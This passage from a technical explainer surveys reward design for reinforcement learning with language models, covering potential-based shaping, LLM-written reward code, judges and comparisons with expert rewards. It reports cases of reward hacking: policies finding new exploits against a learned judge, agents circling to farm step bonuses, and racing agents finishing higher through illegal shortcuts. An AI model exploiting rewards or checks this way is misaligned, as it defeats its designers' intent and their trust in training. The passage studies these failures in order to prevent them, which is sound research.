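Developers can also retrain the judge as the policy changes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) does this for a model that writes abstracts of grant proposals. The judge trains on both current and earlier outputs so that it still detects old exploits. Its accuracy on earlier outputs stayed high. Its accuracy on current outputs repeatedly fell when the policy found a new exploit and recovered as the judge adapted, so the policy trained on unreliable rewards part of the time.

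Yue and Vance removed the judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of model and question set, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of policies trained on the true answer key. The policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could previously answer correctly.

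The method works when agreement among the policy's answers predicts whether they are correct. Qwen was overconfident on one set of questions. Even when 28 of its 32 answers matched, they were wrong more often than right, and it scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matches instead of 20 closed the gap, but choosing the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

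## How do these rewards compare with hand-built and shaped ones?

Engineers added bonuses to sparse rewards long before they could get them from a language model. A bonus for picking up the key, for example, gives an agent something to learn from before it first reaches the goal. But the bonus can also change what the agent learns to do. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door puzzle earns 0.2 for every pickup, can drop the key, and has time to pick it up ten times. Ten pickups would earn 2, while picking up the key once and going straight to the goal would earn only 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

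### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus never has this effect. It uses a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count at full weight. The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses it by moving back. Over an attempt of T steps, the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only two terms remain:

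$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the attempt is over, the bonus adds up to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so this total is the same for every policy. The bonus therefore doesn't change which policy is best.

The table applies this to the puzzle. The potential is 0 without the key, 0.2 with it, 0.4 with the door open and 0 at the end of an attempt, and γ is 1. In the failed attempt, the door opens on the last step, so the attempt ends before the agent can collect any reward for opening it.

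| | Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Ten pickups, nine drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Dropping the key | | | −1.8 |
| Opening the door | +0.2 | | |
| End of the attempt | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total from shaping | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same construction fixes the invented reward model from the first section, which gave 10 for solving the puzzle and 11 for opening the door and then standing in front of it. If the agent receives the changes in the scores instead of the scores, and the score drops to zero at the end, solving the puzzle earns 1 and standing at the door earns nothing. The agent keeps the subgoal bonuses of Pignatelli and colleagues, so they do not have this form.

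The ideal potential would be the value V(s). For the policy that acts usefully nine times in ten, the value rises from 0.53 to 0.59 when the agent picks up the key and falls from 0.59 to 0 when it steps north. Shaping would give rewards of +0.06 and −0.59 for these two steps, which equal the steps' advantages. A language model that could estimate the chance of success from each state would therefore provide excellent step rewards.

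A model that estimated the potential badly would leave the best policy unchanged, but the theorem does not cover how long the agent takes to find that policy. A misleading potential can keep the agent away from useful states until training ends. With GRPO, adding the shaping terms to an attempt's total reward has no effect. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so their totals shift by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. Shaping can help only algorithms that use the rewards of individual steps.

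### What a language model's scores need to qualify

A language model's scores must meet three conditions to serve as a potential. One is that they must be bounded, which is easy to do by limiting them to a range such as 0 to 1.

The scores must also be a fixed function of the state. If a judge scores a state 0.6 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, the 0.1 difference does not cancel. A program can prevent this by storing the first score and using it both times. The state can include the whole record so far, so a process reward model that reads only the steps up to that point can qualify. A judge that reads the finished attempt cannot qualify, because it might score the same beginning differently depending on what came later.

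Finally, the score must be zero when the episode ends. Suppose a judge mistakenly gave 3 to standing at the open door and only 1 to reaching the goal, and the agent kept its last score. Stopping at the door would then earn 3, while reaching the goal would earn 1 + 1 = 2.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) build a framework on the theorem in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. A language model splits the task into subgoals, then scores each state from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential is this score times a constant. They prove that even badly wrong scores leave the best policies unchanged. In their test on a three-state problem, the best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward.

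The proof assumes that an attempt never ends, so that discounting shrinks the last term toward zero. Real attempts end, as in the three-state problem, and the last term remains. With a potential of 1 in every state and γ = 0.9, the shaped value in that problem is 0.90 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state. The leftover term did no harm in this case, but if the final state had a potential of −3 and the other states 0, the agent would do better never to finish.

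The rewards also don't fully cancel when the subgoal changes, because the framework's formula uses the same subgoal in both terms. When the agent picks up the key, its score for "get the key" might be 1. The subgoal then changes to "open the door", and the same state might score only 0.2. The formula never subtracts the missing 0.8, so the agent keeps it as an ordinary bonus. The agent could collect the bonus again if a revised plan returned to the first subgoal. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

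The framework's only training experiment did not use shaping, which would have needed about two calls to the language model for every step. The researchers were running a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor. With the model's subgoals alone, agents in a key-and-door room solved 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for agents without a language model. Each kind of agent had only three runs and trained for about a sixteenth of the usual number of steps. The subgoals could not have helped, because the program that checked for completed subgoals looked for phrases such as "pick up", while the model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again". The agents given subgoals never advanced past the first one in any of their three runs.

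Shaping can preserve the best policy and still be of little use, as another experiment shows. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet, first with a reward that gives frequent hints and then with one closer to the actual task. Switching abruptly between the two gave a final success rate of 16.3%. Smoothing the switch with a potential taken from the agent's own value network gave only 3.6%, and training on the second reward from the start gave 2.2%. Results varied widely over the eight runs of each method. The researchers note that a value network that has not learned enough by the time of the switch adds outdated or noisy estimates.

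### Guessing values instead of rewards

In 2003, Eric Wiewiora and colleagues linked potential-based shaping to giving the agent better initial value estimates while leaving the reward unchanged. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) has a language model supply these estimates, called Q-values. GPT-4o writes a program that lists situations and actions, with high Q-values for actions that should help and low ones for those that should not, such as moving a robot arm away from the drawer it has to open. The agent learns these estimates early in training, then corrects them through ordinary training on real results. A wrong estimate should therefore slow learning without changing the final policy. Wu's proof covers problems with a finite list of states and actions, but the experiments use neural networks and continuous movements.

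Across 20 simulated control tasks, Q-shaping improved on each task's best standard algorithm by an average of 16.87%, measured by the steps needed to reach 80% of peak performance. On four robot-arm tasks, its peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better of Eureka and Text2Reward, two methods that write reward code.

The setup of the comparison favors Q-shaping. Eureka is designed to improve its reward functions over several rounds, but Wu gave it only one round with 16 candidates. Wu also started 20 Q-shaping agents and dropped the weaker 10 early in training, before averaging the results. This selection does not explain the whole effect. The underlying algorithm reached the threshold on only one of the four robot-arm tasks on its own, and on all four with the guesses alone. Adding the selection then shortened training by 4% to 41%.

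### Reward code on thirteen tasks

Most reward code that language models write has no guarantee of this kind. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested such code on nine grid puzzles and four simulated control tasks. They trained agents with PPO under five conditions:

- **No shaping:** the agent receives only the task's own reward.
- **One-shot code:** Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function in a single call.
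- **Refined code:** an agent trains briefly with the function, a program reports its success rate and average reward along with warnings about likely faults, and Claude revises the code. This happens up to three times.
- **Hand-crafted:** people write the function and tune the size of its bonuses.
- **Novelty bonus:** the agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The table shows the average success rate in percent over the last 100 training episodes. The last two rows show average returns instead, because running and hopping have no single moment of success. DoorKey is the key-and-door puzzle in rooms of two sizes.

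| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Refined code | Hand-crafted | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 13.2 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
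| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |
| MultiRoom (six rooms) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reacher (arm with two joints) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 67.5 |
| FetchReach (arm with seven joints) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah (running), return | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 | 1,580 |
| Hopper (hopping), return | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 | 549 |

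Most entries are averages over ten runs. The refined results for running and hopping come from six.

One-shot code did worse than no shaping in LavaGap, FourRooms and the small key-and-door room. On LavaGap, it reached 38.2%, compared with 64.4% for no shaping and 63.1% for the hand-crafted reward. In the larger key-and-door room, it averaged 58.3%, but with a standard deviation of 47.3 points, because some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When the researchers trained agents with five different functions and five random seeds for each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in this room.

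Refinement helped most in tasks with clear stages. In the larger key-and-door room, it raised success to 97.6%, compared with 100% for the hand-crafted reward. In KeyCorridor, it raised success to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the hand-crafted reward. On the other grid puzzles, it was never more than about 6 percentage points ahead of the hand-crafted reward. The novelty bonus did badly partly because its size was fixed. With a bonus one-tenth as large, the agent solved the small key-and-door room every time but succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts in the larger one.

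### What goes wrong in the code

Wang and colleagues found two common faults in one-shot code. The first, reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at each step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps earned as much as reaching the goal, which was worth 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. The second fault is misunderstanding the environment. For example, the model mixed up the numbers that stand for actions, or used information the environment does not provide. This fault disappeared when the prompt described the environment completely. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to make a difference.

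Refinement improved one reward function for the larger key-and-door room. The first version gave 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. In a short training run, the agent solved 29% of attempts. Two revisions removed the reward for holding the key and added bonuses for exploring, which raised the success rate to 67% and then 78%. The final version also dropped the exploration bonuses and penalized the agent for standing still too long. After full training, the agent solved 99% of attempts.

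The final function still does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the agent keeps its bonuses. But it can collect each bonus only once, so repeating an action earns nothing.

### Does the refinement explain the gains?

Besides the revisions, the refined condition differs from the one-shot condition in that its refinement prompt lists common mistakes and its agent trains for up to 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. Several control experiments separate the effects of these factors.

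| Condition | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, 4,500 episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot code, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions based only on success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about faults detected in this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three one-shot functions after short trials | 92.3% | 60.1% |

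Neither extra training nor asking for another version produced the gains on its own. But adding a fixed list of mistakes to the prompt recovered much of the benefit, and the remaining difference between the list and the specific warnings could be due to chance. The difference between refining one function and choosing the best of three could also be due to chance.

In the strictest test, the one-shot model and the refinement receive the same complete description of the environment and the same advice about mistakes, and the refinement starts from the same first function.

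| Model | Task | Informed one-shot | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Haiku, a search that tried two functions, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings did at least as well, with 98.4% and 61.7%. It used the same number of calls and episodes.

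The strong KeyCorridor result is also fragile. The same procedure reached only 55.2% when repeated with five runs, but it reached 86.8% when the researchers removed the written descriptions of events, such as "opened door". The model apparently wrote overly specific reward rules when it had these descriptions.

The warnings themselves could do damage. The program flagged a reward function as exploitable if the reward was high and the success rate was low. Running and hopping have no success rate, so the program recorded it as zero and issued the warning every time. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, training for 1,600 episodes with the default reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for refinement with these faulty warnings. Replacing the warnings with a check on whether returns were rising removed the false alarms but did not improve the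 hopping agent.

### Against expert designers

The best-known claim that language models can design rewards better than people comes from Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, report that Eureka outperformed experts on most of its tasks. Eureka needs no human comments while it searches for a reward, but someone must first write a formula that measures how well a trained agent did. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that this formula can be as hard to write as a reward.

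The LEARN-Opt paper reran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Each run had five rounds of eight candidate reward functions, for a total of 40 per run and 400 per task. The paper also tested its own system, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model writes the performance measures itself from a description of the task. The baseline is the hand-written reward that comes with each task.

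| Task and measure | Hand-written | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid robot, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
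| Opening a cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run of either system did worse than the hand-written reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten runs did better on four. Some of these leads, such as Eureka's on the humanoid, are small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also picked the best run using the same test results they report, which makes it look somewhat better than it would in a new test. A stronger model might need fewer attempts.

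The racing game Gran Turismo 7 provides a harder comparison. Its agent GT Sophy races better than top human players, and reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match GT Sophy starting from a single sentence that told an agent to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship.

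In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and chose the best. One of the researchers commented on that agent's driving, and the comment went into the prompt for the next round. In a separate check, GPT-4.1's choices agreed with those of people familiar with the game 74% of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with each other (79%).

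The researchers ran this search ten times and compared it with two simpler versions. One follows Text2Reward, a method in which the language model writes a single reward function and revises it after human comments. The other works the same way, except that a language model writes the comments. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

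| | Functions written / trained per run | Human comments per run | Valid agents | Agents better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 40 / 20 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One function per round, as in Text2Reward | 4 / 4 | 4 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system without human comments | 40 / 20 | 0 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Three of the ten generated agents beat GT Sophy, which was trained with an expert-designed reward, even though the rules for valid agents favored GT Sophy. The search replaced much of the designers' work with computation. Each trial agent trained for a fifth as long as GT Sophy, so the 20 trial agents in one run took as much training as four copies of GT Sophy. Training one copy takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The human comments mattered more for keeping agents within the rules than for speed, since most agents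 exceeded the limits without them. All the races used the same car and track.

The generated functions closely resembled each other. When the researchers adjusted the weights of the functions' components, the functions became almost perfectly correlated with the best one. Much of the difference between good and bad functions was therefore in the weights, which the language model chose without special tuning. Similarity to GT Sophy's reward did not predict success, so the generated rewards did not succeed by copying the experts.

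These searches judge a reward function by a short training run, which can be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained copies of the same partly trained agent with different rewards and found that the ranking of the rewards was unreliable while the agent was still weak. The best function changed during training in 88% of cases for one set of generated functions and in 50% for another. A search that selects one function early and keeps it may miss a better one or the benefit of switching.

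### Code, direct scores or learned preferences?

Besides writing reward code, a language model can give scores directly or make pairwise comparisons that are used to train a reward model. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues compared these three methods on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a robot arm. Klissarov and a different group of colleagues had already used pairwise comparisons in Motif, an earlier system for NetHack.

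Learning from comparisons was the only method that produced useful rewards in all four domains. Direct scores did almost as well on short web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Written code could match the comparisons on the robot arm, but it needed a stronger language model and either expert demonstrations or specialized knowledge of the task.

Agents trained on learned preferences scored 89.93 on average, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The first figure includes an extra training step for the robot arm. The original reward led to a success rate of only 15% on one of the arm's tasks, so the researchers first trained the image model on captions written by GPT-4o. Klissarov and colleagues do not claim that such rewards are generally better than expert ones, since an expert can always put the same knowledge into a reward.

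The learned scores work well partly because they resemble values. In a key-and-door room, they rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, and the agent learned in a fraction of the steps it needed with the goal reward alone. In Wordle, they correlated almost perfectly with the values of a near-optimal policy. Such scores would make good potentials, but the agents in these experiments received them directly as rewards. The shaping theorem therefore does not apply, and an agent could exploit the scores, for example by waiting in a high-scoring state.

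The methods also differ greatly in cost. Writing reward code is cheap. Wang and colleagues recorded 466 calls, which cost an estimated $9.49 in total. The larger expense is training an agent to test each candidate reward.

Direct scoring needs the language model during training. In the study by Hounwanou and colleagues, each planning call took about 52 seconds. At that rate, two calls per step for 30,000 steps would take 36 days, although a call that returns only a number would be faster. Storing the scores would reduce calls in a small grid where the agent often returns to the same state, but would reduce them very little on open-ended tasks, where almost every state is new.

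| | Written code | Direct scores | Learned preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Good if the code can access the right quantities, but varies between attempts | Good on short tasks, weaker on NetHack | Most consistent across the four domains |
| Cost per training step | Negligible | Up to two language model calls | One pass through a small network |
| Inspection | People can read every rule and weight | People can read the prompt and any written reasons | People can only examine the scores |

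Readable reward code is easier to correct than a network. A developer can see a reward of 0.02 per step in the code and remove it, but in a network the same fault shows up only as a pattern of scores. Reading the code does not reveal every problem, though. In the Gran Turismo functions, the components were often sound but the weights were not, and the researchers had to train agents to find out which weights worked.

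### When a checkable result is enough

If a program can check the result and the policy already succeeds sometimes, the agent may not need any of these rewards. With the task's own reward alone, agents succeeded in 99.8% of attempts in the small key-and-door room, and no other condition did better on LavaGap or FourRooms. On the hopping task, training longer with the default reward helped more than any redesign.

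This stops working in the larger key-and-door room, where agents without shaping succeeded in only 2.3% of attempts, and training them 50% longer raised this to only 4.7%. How often a policy succeeds by itself is therefore a useful guide to whether it needs shaping. If a language model policy solves a task in a quarter of its attempts, a GRPO group of eight contains at least one success about 90% of the time. If it solves the task once in a hundred attempts, that falls to about 8%, and most groups provide no learning signal. Agrawal and colleagues' results with *VeriGate* fit this pattern, since step scores for mathematics helped when every solution in a group was wrong but hurt when they completely replaced the answer check.

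The check must also cover everything the designer cares about. In Gran Turismo, a program can read an agent's finishing position directly from the game, but some agents finished higher by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers therefore also had to measure time off the track and time in contact with other cars, and these measures only approximate good sportsmanship.
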